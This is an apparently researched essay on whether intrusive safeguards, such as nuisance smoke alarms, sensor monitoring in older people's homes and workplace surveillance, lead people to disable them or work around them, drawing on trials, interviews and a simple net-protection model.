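# How intrusive oversight leads users to disable AI safety features

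## The claim, its terms and how to test it

A safety feature, or safeguard, is any part of a system that exists to prevent harm, such as an alarm, check, warning or monitor. It works only while it is on, and the people it protects can often turn it off. Household smoke alarms are a small, well-measured example. *Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?* (Yang, Jones and colleagues, 2011) describes a randomised trial in rural Iowa. Some homes received ionisation alarms, which detect fine particles from cooking, and others received photoelectric alarms, which are less sensitive to them. Three and a half years later, 26% of households with an ionisation alarm near the kitchen reported a false alarm in the past year, compared with 13% of those with a photoelectric one. By then, 80.0% of the ionisation alarms still worked, compared with 86.4% of the photoelectric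 alarms. The most common defect was a missing battery.

The same worry applies to much more elaborate safeguards: motion sensors in older people's homes, software that tracks employees, barcode checks on hospital medicines, locked insulin pumps, attention warnings in cars, permission prompts in AI coding agents, age checks on websites, the scanning of chatbot conversations, and chatbots that refuse legitimate requests. In each setting, the claim is that a safeguard's intrusion causes people to object, which leads some of them to switch it off or find a workaround, which reduces protection. A workaround is a way to get the task done that skips or defeats the safeguard without formally removing it.

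Any link in this chain can fail. People may object to a safeguard but comply anyway, as most Iowa households did with their noisier alarms. Those who bypass it may be too few to have much effect on the total harm, and some of them may never have objected to it. The claim also has a weak and a strong version. The weak version, that intrusion makes some people bypass a safeguard, is hardly in doubt. The strong version is that so many people bypass it, or such vulnerable people, that a milder safeguard would have prevented more harm.

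"Intrusive oversight" here means supervision that watches, interrupts or blocks people more than they think its purpose justifies. If the only evidence that they object is that they bypass it, the claim is true by definition. A fair test needs separate evidence of the objection, such as complaints, interviews, or a comparison with a less intrusive version of the same device.

### Watching, interrupting and blocking

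Safeguards intrude by watching, interrupting or blocking people, who tend to call all three invasions of privacy. A camera in a living room watches people. A smoke alarm interrupts them, as does a coding agent that asks permission before it runs a command. A locked insulin pump blocks its owner from changing a setting. Many safeguards combine these intrusions. For example, an age check that requires an identity document collects information about visitors and blocks them until they provide the document.

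If privacy is about where information about a person goes, only watching concerns privacy in the strict sense. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who gave the most influential account of this kind, argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that information about people should move only in ways that suit the setting it came from. Each setting has norms of appropriateness, which govern what information belongs there, and norms of distribution, which govern who may pass it on to whom. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, illustrates norms of distribution with the example of a physician who may share a patient's symptoms or family history with other doctors to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name.

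On this view, whether sharing information violates privacy depends on the norms of the setting, not on whether the information is secret. A sensor that alerts a daughter when her father gets up three times in the night may fit the norms of family care, but giving the same record to an insurer would break them. A person can also keep a privacy interest after telling a trusted party something, or while walking down a public street. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* criticizes Nissenbaum's theory but calls it at least a leading candidate for the dominant theory among law and computer science scholars who work on policy.

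A smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast, by contrast, passes on no information about the cook. Wider definitions of privacy would cover more than the passing of information. Ruth Gavison, quoted in Shmatikov's lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defined privacy as a limit on others' access to a person "through information, attention, or physical proximity", so a supervisor hovering at someone's shoulder would count even without taking notes. The legal scholar Daniel Solove's taxonomy of privacy harms covers the collection, processing and dissemination of information, but also includes "invasion", under which disturbing someone's peace or interfering with their decisions can be a privacy harm. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) used this taxonomy in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* to sort the privacy concerns in 100 studies of young people and AI.

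The narrower usage is more useful here because the remedies differ. If people object to being watched, the designer can change who sees the data, how long it is kept, or whether it leaves the device. Those changes wouldn't help with the kitchen alarm, which needs to give fewer false alarms. The US standards agency NIST expects that cutting nuisance alarms would tend to reduce deliberate disabling. When a safeguard blocks someone, that person needs a legitimate way to proceed, which better data handling and fewer false alarms may not provide.

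### Why intrusion might lead to bypassing

Psychologists and security researchers have proposed at least three mechanisms, and they do not predict the same behaviour.

The oldest is reactance, the motive to regain a freedom that feels threatened. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into four steps: a person believes they are free to do something; something limits or removes that freedom; the person becomes motivated to get it back; and they act on that motive. They may do the forbidden thing, encourage others to do it, or turn against whoever imposed the limit. The forbidden option also often becomes more attractive. If every attempt to restore the freedom fails, people may give up and feel defeated, so resistance to a restriction they can't overcome need not last.

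Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, tested the theory. They told students at Duke University that they would write essays on one side or the other of several public questions, and that a partner would choose the side. Each student received a note, supposedly from the partner, that picked the side the student already favoured. Some notes put this as a preference, "if it's all right with you", and others as a decision. Students who got the polite note moved 1.37 points further towards their own side on a 31-point scale. Students who got the order, and expected the partner to decide all five essays, moved 4.17 points away from it. Those who expected only one such order moved 0.27 points away, which did not differ reliably from the polite group's shift.

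The experiment is relevant to safeguards because the students resisted an instruction to do what they already wanted to do. A person may agree that fire safety matters and still resent an order about it, and may resent it more if further orders seem likely to follow. Sensenig and Brehm also checked whether the students just disliked the bossy partner, but ratings of likability and competence did not differ reliably between groups. The experiment measured the opinions of 90 students on a questionnaire within one session, and did not test whether people would switch off a safeguard. Sensenig and Brehm expected reactance to weaken persuasion more often than to reverse it. Rosenberg and colleagues report fairly consistent evidence that harsher threats and more controlling language arouse more reactance, but sparse evidence for one of Brehm and Brehm's later proposals, that threatening a larger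 proportion of someone's freedoms does the same.

A second mechanism is a loss of felt responsibility. When someone else checks their conduct, people may come to feel that good conduct is the checker's job. Thiel, a researcher who found more rule-breaking among monitored workers, told Brink News that frequent monitoring makes employees feel they no longer control their choices, so they lose their sense of moral responsibility. Fortune (2022) described the same idea as a shift of responsibility onto the authority behind the surveillance. This mechanism explains reactions to being watched much better than reactions to a beeping alarm. Unusually, it also predicts that the harm should spread beyond the safeguard to unrelated lateness, theft or slack work.

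The third comes from computer security and involves no resentment. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. They concluded that people weigh a rule's burdens and benefits for themselves, along with those they think it has for the organisation. People will put only so much effort into following rules, and Beautement and colleagues found that compliance wanes beyond that limit. Managers should therefore treat employees' willingness to comply like a financial budget and use it on the rules that matter most.

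Angela Sasse's lecture slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security* add that the burden people perceive counts for more than the burden an engineer could measure, and that it accumulates across tasks. Her examples include an employee with two laptops who spent half an hour a day logging in, and the "mouse-jigglers" and dipping-bird toys that keep a computer from locking its screen. This matters for testing the claim because the bypass rate of a new safeguard depends partly on every other safeguard its users already put up with. People may tolerate a check in one workplace and bypass the same check in another. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) recounts Cormac Herley's argument that users who reject security advice are being economically rational.

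The seventeen interviews can suggest that employees have a compliance budget, but they cannot measure it, and nobody in the study observed the point at which a given employee stopped complying. The evidence better supports the idea as a description of how people explain their own behaviour. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, similarly identifies the perceived conflict between security and productive work as the main reason for non-compliance.

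These mechanisms can operate together, but a designer can sometimes tell them apart by testing different changes. If the cause is reactance, offering a choice or an explanation should reduce bypassing even when the safeguard takes just as long to use. If the cause is the compliance budget, a faster check helps much more than a polite explanation, which gives users one more thing to read. If the cause is lost responsibility, giving people back some control over their own conduct might help more than speed or politeness.

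### A simple model of net protection

Whether bypassing defeats a safeguard is partly a matter of arithmetic. The following model is an illustration, with invented numbers. Take all the harm that would happen with no safeguard as 1. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of dangerous events that the safeguard stops while it is in use. Let *b* be the bypass rate, the share of people who switch it off, avoid it or defeat it. Let *d* be the extra harm where the bypassers go, on the same scale. Then:

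Net protection = *c*(1 − *b*) − *b*·*d*

The first term is the protection of users who keep the safeguard. The second matters when users who bypass it end up worse off than if it had never existed. This can happen through displacement, which is a move from a supervised service to one with fewer safeguards. If bypassing the safeguard only leaves users unprotected, *d* is zero.

Suppose a mild safeguard catches 80% of dangerous events and 5% of people bypass it. With *d* = 0, net protection is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A stricter version catches 95%, but 30% of people bypass it, so net protection falls to 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665. The stricter version would protect more than the mild one only if fewer than 20% of people bypassed it, since 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76.

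Displacement lowers that threshold. If *d* is 0.2 for both versions, the mild one scores 0.75 and the strict one 0.605, and the strict one now needs a bypass rate below about 17% to score higher than the mild one. The strict version is still far better than no safeguard. Net protection turns negative only when *b* exceeds *c*/(*c* + *d*), which in this example means more than 82% of people bypassing the safeguard, and in this model it cannot turn negative when *d* is zero. The claim that a strict safeguard does less good than a mild one therefore needs much weaker evidence than the claim that it does more harm than good.

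So far we have assumed that everyone carries the same risk. If people who bypass the safeguard carry more risk than average, the bypass rate understates the loss. The formula then becomes *c*(1 − *r*) − *r*·*d*, where *r* is the share of total risk that escapes the safeguard. With *d* still at zero, the same two safeguards compare as follows:

| Bypassers' risk, relative to the average person | Mild version (5% bypass) | Strict version (30% bypass) | Strict version wins while its bypass rate is below |
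|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.78 | 0.81 | 36% |
| Equal | 0.76 | 0.665 | 20% |
| Double | 0.72 | 0.38 | 12% |

The conclusion reverses between the first row and the second, although the same number of people bypass the warning in both. A 30% bypass rate may be tolerable if the people who disable the warning are mostly careful experts, but even 15% is too much if they are mostly the people it was meant for.

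There are hints of both patterns in the smoke alarm trial. Yang and colleagues found working alarms in 75.0% of homes with a smoker, where discarded cigarettes can start fires, and 84.9% of homes without one. But the difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for other household characteristics. Homes with someone aged 65 or over were more likely to have a working alarm than other homes (88.0% against 78.5%).

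The model leaves out a good deal. People may bypass a safeguard one day and use it the next. They may also replace it with their own precautions, which would make *d* negative. The largest practical difficulty is that investigators often know none of the three numbers. Even the catch rate is uncertain for AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses as a key challenge for policymakers. Saha and colleagues found that evaluations of protections for young people often measured technical performance rather than protection from harm, which in the model's terms means estimating only *c*. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), on AI in scholarly publishing, recommends also judging safeguards by their errors, the human work they create and how behaviour changes after deployment. It adds that sophisticated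 users may adapt to a control while ordinary users still face its false alarms, an unfairness the formula doesn't capture.

The length of a test also matters. One year after installation, the two kinds of smoke alarm in Iowa were almost equally likely to work, at 93.5% and 94.6%. The gap had appeared by the visit at three and a half years. An evaluation that ended after twelve months would have recorded the nuisance but no loss of protection.

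### Rival explanations and five questions

People bypass safeguards for many reasons, so a bypass alone does not prove that the safeguard was intrusive. Some people act out of malice because they want to do what the control prevents. When a thief covers a camera, that is evidence that the camera matters, and loosening the control for the thief's comfort would be a mistake. Others act from convenience. They have no complaint about the safeguard and would take any shorter route. Faulty equipment can also force a bypass, as when a scanner cannot read a label and a nurse has to either skip the scan or delay the patient's care. Other people do not know that the rule exists.

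Convenience is the hardest of these to separate from intrusion, because the compliance budget counts effort in the same way as any other burden. The difference is whether people think the burden is out of proportion to its purpose. Skipping a two-second check is a matter of convenience if the person calls the check reasonable, while someone who pulls an alarm's battery after its fifth false alarm in a week is reacting to intrusion.

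The best interview evidence on motives comes from office security. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews at a multinational company and lists three causes of non-compliance: people did not know the risk or the rule, compliance took too much effort, or the prescribed mechanism made compliance impossible. All 118 employees understood that the information they handled was sensitive, and 108 described active steps to protect it. Some had replaced official procedures they found unworkable with their own, a practice the paper calls shadow security. Nineteen said they behaved securely because it took little effort or was part of something they were already doing. These findings are evidence against malice as the usual motive, but the evidence is limited because participants volunteered in response to a company newsletter in which the head of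 information security encouraged them to take part. An employee who was stealing data had little reason to volunteer.

People can give their reasons in interviews, but an experiment can show whether changing the intrusion changes the behaviour. Smoke alarm studies are useful here too. In *Ionization and photoelectric smoke alarms in rural Alaskan homes*, ionisation alarms had more than eight times the false alarm rate of photoelectric ones. After six months, residents had disconnected 19% of the ionisation alarms and 4% of the photoelectric ones. In Iowa, Yang and colleagues assigned the alarms at random, so the difference in how many still worked cannot be due to the kind of household that buys each type. Alarms with reported false alarms had about half the odds of still working. Adjusting for those reports reduced the estimated effect of alarm type by a little over 15%, and the effect was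 no longer statistically significant.

So false alarms explain part of the gap, but perhaps not most of it. Of the 105 dead alarms, 40 had a missing battery, and the definition of "dead" also covered units that failed to sound. Counting all 105 as bypassed would overstate the effect of annoyance, even in a trial as clean as this one.

Outside a trial, it can also be unclear whether monitoring leads to misconduct or misconduct leads to monitoring. Managers may watch teams that already break rules most closely, so monitoring and misconduct would be correlated even if monitoring deterred some misconduct. Five questions help distinguish these possibilities in a given case.

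1. What was protected? The answer should name the harm and, where possible, the catch rate. If a safeguard stops little, bypassing it costs little.
2. What did people object to? They may mind watching, interruption or a block, and their complaint may concern the purpose, the manner or the sheer frequency.
3. How many got around it? A bypass rate needs a denominator. The share of people who ever bypass a safeguard can be far higher than the share of uses in which they do so.
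4. What was lost? This depends on how much risk the bypassers carried, where they went and whether they took precautions of their own. Counting bypasses does not count injuries.
5. Was intrusion the cause? The strongest evidence comes from varying the intrusion while the protection stays the same, ideally at random, and waiting long enough for people to adapt. Interviews and before-and-after comparisons count for less, and a bare correlation between strict oversight and bad behaviour counts for very little.

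## Motion sensors and alarms in older people's homes

An older person who falls and cannot get up may lie on the floor for hours before anyone comes, at risk of pressure sores, dehydration, hypothermia, pneumonia and death. Two kinds of safeguard address this danger. Call alarms (pendants, pull cords or bells) summon a warden, nurse or call centre, but only when someone uses them. Passive monitoring uses sensors to track movement around the home and sends an alert when the pattern looks wrong, without the resident having to do anything.

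Pendant alarms don't monitor the people who wear them, so if older people also leave pendants unused, surveillance can't be the only reason that home safeguards fail.

### Call alarms that people do not use

Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people aged over 90, mostly in Cambridge, England, for a year. Eighty-six of them had some kind of call alarm. In 143 falls, the person was alone and could not get up without help. The person had an alarm in 141 of those falls but did not use it in 113 (80%). In 38 of the 141 falls, the person was on the floor for more than an hour, and in 37 of those they had not used the alarm.

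When people did call for help, it usually came quickly. Only one or two of the 28 falls in which someone used an alarm led to more than an hour on the floor. In one of these, a care home resident took over an hour to crawl round her bed to the bell. About 33% of the falls without a call ended in a long wait, compared with 4% to 7% of those with one. This gap overstates the effect of using an alarm, because the people who didn't call were different from those who did. Severe cognitive impairment was the only personal characteristic that predicted a long time on the floor, and someone with advanced dementia may be unable to work an alarm or get help in any other way.

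Non-use was also highest where it seems to have done the least harm. In care homes and hospitals, people did not use the alarm in 62 of 66 such falls (94%), but only 8% of all falls there led to an hour or more on the floor. In sheltered housing, where tenants have their own flats and a warden on call, people did not use it in 23 of 39 falls (59%), yet 27% of all falls led to an hour or more on the floor. Anyone who looked only at the bypass rate would conclude that care homes were the main problem.

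Fleming and Brayne collected comments from participants and carers about why alarms went unused, but didn't count how many gave each reason. One participant saw no need for an alarm because a niece lived next door and would hear a bang on the wall. Another hung the pendant on the back of a chair. A third took it off at bedtime, fell while undressing, and couldn't reach it. This participant lay there all night until someone delivering a newspaper heard a call through the intercom. One man's pendant failed after a power cut, and a woman who fell outside her flat assumed hers wouldn't work in the street.

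People did not use their pendants because they did not think of themselves as likely to fall, had not got into the habit of wearing them, or could not reach or operate them. Very little of this was a protest about privacy. The nearest thing to an objection came from those who disliked what a call might lead to. One woman was wearing her pendant but did not press it "for fear of being taken into hospital". Another participant wanted to get up unaided and found it annoying to need help. A daughter said that her mother refused a pendant because she thought it would keep going off by mistake. The mother already had emergency pull cords in each room, and she often left the kitchen and bathroom lights off and moved about in the dark in case she pulled the wrong cord.

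For people with cognitive impairment, Fleming and Brayne suggest automatic fall detectors that do not depend on the wearer. These would still work when someone forgets a pendant or cannot reach a button. But they would also remove the choice not to call for help, which the woman who feared hospital could make by not pressing her pendant.

### QuietCare in six apartment buildings

Berridge (2015), in *Active subjects of passive monitoring*, studied how older people responded to QuietCare, a passive monitoring system. A non-profit housing organisation in a US city had offered it for six years to the residents of six subsidised buildings, for $5 to $15 a month. The residents lived independently and could turn it down. Berridge, Chan and Choi (2019), in *Sensor-Based Passive Remote Monitoring and Discordant Values*, looked more closely at the immigrants among them.

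QuietCare had five connected sensors, none of them a camera. Four covered the bathroom door, the bedroom door, the apartment door and the refrigerator, and the fifth measured temperature. The system sent an alert if nobody passed through the bedroom door in the morning, if someone stayed in the bathroom beyond a given time, or if nothing moved in the home for a given period. A call centre then phoned the resident. If the resident did not answer, the operator tried the family members listed as emergency contacts. If they did not answer either, the operator sometimes sent for the emergency medical service. Relatives and social workers could also look up changes in the resident's usual movements.

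Twenty-three residents were using the system at the time of the study, and eight had given it up in the previous 12 months. Roughly a quarter (8 of 31) therefore withdrew in a year, though the numbers are small and residents also join, die and move away. Far more residents refused the system than gave it up. Social workers reported that none of the more than 200 Russian-speaking residents had agreed to have the sensors.

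The study drew on interviews with 41 people: 15 current users, five former users, 11 emergency contacts and 10 staff. The other three former users declined to take part, so the study's only account of their reasons for giving up the system comes from social workers. All three were Chinese American or Korean American, and residents from these groups gave up the system at the highest rate.

### What residents did

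The most direct way to avoid monitoring was to have the sensors removed, but Berridge found that residents who kept them also worked around them. Some hurried in the bathroom because staying too long would set off an alert. Some avoided sleeping in a recliner, presumably because someone who sleeps in the living room does not pass through the bedroom door in the morning. One resident who had fallen moved across the floor so the sensors would not report the fall.

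These workarounds differ greatly in their consequences. A person who gives up the recliner loses some comfort but stays protected. Hurrying in the bathroom may increase the risk of a fall. The resident who moved across the floor defeated the system during the event it was meant to detect, but would still appear in the housing organisation's records as an active user. The count of 23 users therefore overstates how many people the system protected, though nobody measured by how much.

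People may also change their habits without being able to point to a particular alert as the cause. *Medicaid Becomes the First Third-Party Payer to Cover Passive Remote Monitoring*, an analysis of US public insurance for people on low incomes, cites a warning from Weber and colleagues that people under monitoring may "normalize" their behaviour and so lose some of their autonomy. In slides for a keynote talk, Berridge (2021) quotes a client of the home food delivery service Meals on Wheels who spoke of being afraid to do things while watched. Asked for an example, the client laughed and described going to the refrigerator to cheat on a diet. A refrigerator sensor can show that someone is eating, but it can also make them feel guilty about having a snack.

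### Why residents objected

False alarms were the main trigger among the residents who left the programme at the highest rate, largely because of their effect on the family. A false alert could interrupt a son or daughter at work or send them on a long drive to check on a parent. Berridge and colleagues report that this particularly troubled Chinese and Korean residents, who were anxious not to burden their children. According to the social workers, the parents begged to be let out of the programme, although their children did not complain about the calls.

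The worst false alarms brought an emergency crew. One Korean-speaking woman was out when a crew responded to an alert and broke down her door. The building superintendent then told her to pay for it. She did not speak enough English to argue, and she was still visibly upset two years later. She gave up the sensors. Berridge also describes a resident, possibly the same woman, who had her door broken in by a crew after a single false alarm. She then refused every kind of alert system, including ones that would have worked only when she chose to use them.

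Users also complained about disrupted routines. The alert rules were based on the assumption that people sleep in their bedrooms, get up in the morning and do not linger in the bathroom. Berridge found that such assumptions caused unwanted disruption for many users and threatened their "behavioural autonomy", meaning their freedom to act as they like at home. This complaint explains the hurrying and the avoided recliner better than it explains the withdrawals.

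The Russian-speaking residents mostly had a different objection, which fewer false alarms would not have resolved. Most of them already had an emergency button through Medicaid and thought the sensors added too little. They also wanted care from a person. A social worker reported their view as "Why should I depend on a piece of plastic for my life?" Some Chinese and Korean residents did not want early intervention to prolong a severely impaired life, and fewer false alarms would not have won them over either.

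The feeling of being watched is the hardest reason to assess. Some residents suspected that the sensors were cameras, and social workers avoided the words "monitor" and "image" when describing the system. In *Breathing Room in Monitored Space*, Berridge (2016) found that staff also hid from residents their reasons for following up on alerts. Staff worried that residents would feel invaded and become dissatisfied, and knew that many users did not understand how much the system could do. Residents could hardly complain about surveillance that staff concealed, so the interviews probably understate this objection.

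They probably also overstate how willing the users were. Berridge's dissertation, *Decision Making and Use of Remote Monitoring Technology*, describes supervisors who pressed social workers to sell the system to largely uninterested residents. One Chinese-speaking social worker told Berridge and colleagues that her clients accepted it because she had promoted it and they did not want to give her a hard time. People who agree to sensors out of politeness are likely to give them up the first time they become a serious nuisance.

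This evidence suggests that residents who withdrew did so mainly because of false alarms and the fear of burdening family, while the largest group that refused did so mainly because they preferred human help. Both findings rely heavily on social workers' accounts of residents, which Berridge and colleagues list as a limitation. Intrusion was also a cause at this site, but more of it came from the phone calls and the broken door than from data collection.

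### Disagreement between caregivers and older people

Relatives and staff at the QuietCare buildings tended to care about safety and efficiency. Residents cared about safety too, along with autonomy, privacy, control and contact with other people. Wrigley (2026) found a similar difference in a much larger survey, described in *Attitudes, Privacy, and Adoption Barriers in the AgeTech Sector*, a report from the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum. Wrigley surveyed 1,000 Americans aged 55 and over and 1,005 caregivers of older adults. Each respondent rated two of four hypothetical products, chosen at random.

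| Hypothetical product | Caregivers comfortable | Older adults comfortable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion with a camera that caregivers can look through | 43.9% | 28.5% | 15.5 |
| Savings app that tracks location and health data | 45.5% | 31.6% | 13.8 |
| Pill dispenser that sends alerts to caregivers | 53.6% | 45.0% | 8.6 |
| AI financial manager that flags possible fraud | 37.7% | 30.8% | 6.9 |

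Wrigley concludes that caregivers see monitoring features as a way to reduce their workload, while older adults experience them as surveillance. The camera result is consistent with this. But the pill dispenser also reports to caregivers, and older adults were more comfortable with it than with any other product in the survey. They may accept a report about one specific thing, such as a missed dose, far more readily than a camera in the living room. The survey results are not enough to confirm this, because the products were hypothetical and differed in many ways besides the camera.

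The two groups were also separate samples, not pairs of parents and children. The older adults were 68 on average, and many caregivers may have been thinking of someone older and frailer. Some of the gap could therefore reflect different needs rather than disagreement about the same person.

Consent causes sharper conflict. About 79% of the older adults rejected a caregiver consenting on their behalf, while 74.6% of caregivers said the older person never asked to reverse the decision once monitoring was in place. Wrigley thinks this likely reflects a permanent loss of control over data rather than continuing enthusiasm. The older people may equally have been content, or not have known they could ask. The QuietCare interviews are a reason not to treat silence as agreement, because residents changed their habits, and one hid a fall, while the sensors stayed on the doors.

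### Evidence that monitoring helps and that people accept it

The most favourable result for QuietCare comes from assisted living, where staff are on site to respond. *A Passive Monitoring System in Assisted Living Facilities* (Patel and Gunnarsson, 2012) compared two facilities with the same owner over 52 weeks. The one with QuietCare recorded 25 falls among about 39 residents, and the one without it recorded 69 among about 42. The facility with QuietCare also had fewer hospital admissions, 48 against 57, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

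This comparison can't establish that QuietCare reduced falls, though a fall rate well under half the other facility's would be a large benefit. The facilities weren't randomly assigned, and there was only one with QuietCare and one without, so any difference in staffing or in how staff recorded falls would look like an effect of the sensors. Residents of the facility without QuietCare also needed somewhat more care at the start, and the analysis has no earlier data to show whether that facility already had more falls. The lead author worked for GE Healthcare, which had a commercial interest in the system.

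BCP Council's *Acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* reports a similar change after six homes in the south of England installed sound monitors. Falls dropped by 49.2% and ambulance callouts by 63.7%, and five of the six homes saw positive outcomes. These figures compare the homes before and after installation, so other changes in the homes may have contributed. The evidence for ordinary housing is more limited. *Adopting and Embedding Home Sensors in Social Care* (2025), a study of three English local authorities, reports that the evidence on effectiveness comes only from feasibility pilots.

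There is better evidence that some people live happily with sensors. Caldeira, Nurain and colleagues (2023), in *How do I compare to the other people?*, held more than 70 interviews with 12 older adults over two and a half years. All of them lived alone, with a motion sensor in each room and others on the outside doors. The system used these sensors to estimate every 30 seconds which room the person was in. Participants did not find it intrusive and raised no substantial privacy concerns.

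In some respects, this system collected more detail than QuietCare did, but the study differed in that participants saw their own records and discussed them with the researchers. They were interested in measures such as time spent out of the house, which they saw as a sign of an active life. Twelve volunteers who stay with a study for that long are not typical of older people, but their experience is evidence against the idea that motion sensors are inherently intrusive.

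A trial in the US Pacific Northwest tested sensors among people more like Berridge's residents. Fritz, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026), in *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place*, recruited older adults with chronic illnesses and incomes at or below the poverty line. Sixty-three people consented, and 15 withdrew, 14 of them before installation. Their reasons included privacy, but seven withdrew because internet providers asked them too many personal and financial questions when they tried to sign up for a free connection. Only one of the 49 people who had the sensors installed withdrew.

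The low withdrawal rate is surprising because the system sent so many unnecessary alerts. It sent 4,719 alerts over about six months, roughly four a week for each home, and 93% required no action. Participants answered fewer than 2% of the emails and 8% of the follow-up texts. Yet the 33 who rated the system gave it an average of 8.68 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. Another 15 gave no rating and may have liked it less.

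How the team handled alerts probably explains much of the difference from QuietCare. The system sent messages only in office hours and did not repeat the same alert within a week. If neither the participant nor a chosen support person replied, a community health worker phoned, often speaking the participant's own language. QuietCare's operators opened every call in English, which frightened some residents. Participants in the trial valued the calls from health workers and nurses more than anything else about the system. The researchers had also told them that it was not for emergencies, so an unnecessary alert usually led to a friendly conversation, whereas one from QuietCare might have brought a crew to the door.

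The comparison is also limited because a system that waits until nine on Monday morning to report a quiet weekend can be less intrusive, but it can't get help to someone who falls on Saturday night. QuietCare was intrusive partly because it was meant to do that harder job.

### What control for residents would change

Berridge argues that designers and care staff should give residents an "opportunity for boundary management", meaning a way to decide when the system observes them and who learns what. There is little direct evidence on such controls. None of these studies gave only some residents a pause button or a choice of recipients and then compared how many in each group kept the sensors. They report cases where the lack of control led to a withdrawal or a workaround, and a few where residents had more say.

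Letting older people choose who receives alerts addresses the best-documented reason for leaving. The Chinese and Korean parents who gave up QuietCare did so to stop the calls to their children. Some might have stayed if the alerts could have gone first to a neighbour or a social worker. Similarly, one participant in the trial by Fritz and colleagues asked the team to stop alerting a support person because "I don't want to alarm her!" This participant also thought the alerts were inaccurate.

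Letting residents see their own data also seems to help, judging by the long study from Caldeira and colleagues, though its participants may have been comfortable with sensors from the start. The same paper describes attempts to make monitoring mutual, including the Presence Clock, a pair of clocks that show an older person and a caregiver each other's activity. Such devices give the older person something in return for being observed, but the relationship remains unequal because only the older person is receiving care.

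Letting users pause the alerts would help with the complaints about routine. Someone who wanted a long bath or a night in the recliner could switch them off for a few hours instead of hurrying or giving up the habit. However, people might fall during the pause. If every user paused the system for two hours a day and falls were equally likely at all hours, about 8% of falls would happen while the alerts were off. If a quarter of users would otherwise withdraw within the year, as at the QuietCare buildings, and those who withdrew counted as unprotected for the whole year, the system would still cover more falls with the pause than without it, provided withdrawals dropped below about 18%. They would have to drop further if people mostly paused the system in the bathroom, where a wet floor makes a fall more likely.

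These controls work only if residents know what the system does. About half of the respondents to Wrigley's survey could not tell whether the products they rated respected users' privacy, and many QuietCare users did not understand the extent of the system in their own apartments. A pause button is little use to someone who doesn't know there is a sensor on the refrigerator. Staff would have to explain the sensors plainly before installing them and, when they call after an alert, say why. The staff in Berridge's study avoided doing so because they expected some residents to object. Explaining the system might lead a few more residents to refuse it at the start, but fewer to withdraw later.

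## Surveillance at work

Residents of the QuietCare buildings could ask staff to remove the sensors. Employees rarely have that option, because the employer owns the cameras, the laptops and the monitoring software. Chase Thiel, a business professor whose research links monitoring to rule-breaking, told BRINK News that employees generally reject monitoring but that he saw no sign of companies giving it up. Employees who get around a monitor therefore usually leave it running, and either put on a performance for whoever is watching or shift their effort or misconduct to something nobody checks.

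Jean (2022), in *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires*, interviewed Johnathan Williams, a manager at a truck stop in Laramie, Wyoming. Some of his staff, including some of his best, disliked having the company record every second of their shifts. He had noticed that his mechanics tended to go straight to the bathroom after finishing a job. This doesn't establish that they were avoiding the cameras, since mechanics have other reasons to use the bathroom after a job. Williams also saw some use in the recordings, which helped keep staff safe and could prove that someone had been working if the time clock failed.

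### Cheating under surveillance

In *Stripped of agency*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) argue that monitoring can increase employee "deviance", from lateness and slack work to theft and sabotage. In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Bonner, Thiel and colleagues describe two studies behind the argument. The first surveyed more than 100 US employees, some of them monitored. The monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose.

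The survey cannot show that monitoring caused any of this. Managers may watch rule-breaking teams most closely, or a bad manager might both watch staff closely and give them other reasons to skip work.

In the second study, an experiment, the researchers gave another 200 US employees a series of tasks, told half that they would be under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. Those who expected surveillance were more likely to cheat. Because the researchers decided who was told about the surveillance, it could not have been a response to earlier misconduct, so the experiment shows that announcing surveillance can increase cheating. It doesn't show how often this happens in real workplaces, where people have much more to lose because they can be fired for cheating.

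Bonner and colleagues accept that monitoring deters some misconduct, such as theft by shop workers who know they will lose their jobs if a camera catches them. They expect it to backfire where employers also depend on people's own sense of right and wrong. In their studies, monitored participants were more likely to say that the authority figure in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. This fits the lost-responsibility mechanism, but it is weaker evidence than the cheating result, because people who have broken a rule have a motive to blame someone else.

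Fair treatment weakened the effect. Thiel told BRINK News that employees who felt their company treated them fairly overall were less likely to feel a loss of control when monitoring began, and did not go on to misbehave. But he said monitoring also tends to make a workplace seem less fair, because people feel they have less control and privacy. An employer with a reputation for fairness may be able to introduce monitoring without prompting misbehavior, but the monitoring can weaken that reputation.

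### Curtains in a phone factory

*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) studied a factory in southern China with 14,000 workers, where workers followed the rules because they were being watched, which lowered output. Managers could see across the whole floor, and coloured hats showed each person's role and rank. Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary operators for a month, and only three senior managers knew who they were.

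The other operators soon taught the students two ways to do the same job. The official way to fit barcoded covers to circuit boards was to handle each sticker, cover and board in turn, then take every board out again to scan it. When nobody was watching, operators scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll and fitted the covers in batches. One student judged that this made applying the barcodes at least four times faster. Lines also used more operators than the rules allowed, and the extra ones went to a rest area when an important visitor came. One line's whiteboard showed exactly 240 units hour after hour because the person filling it in wrote down the target without checking the real count.

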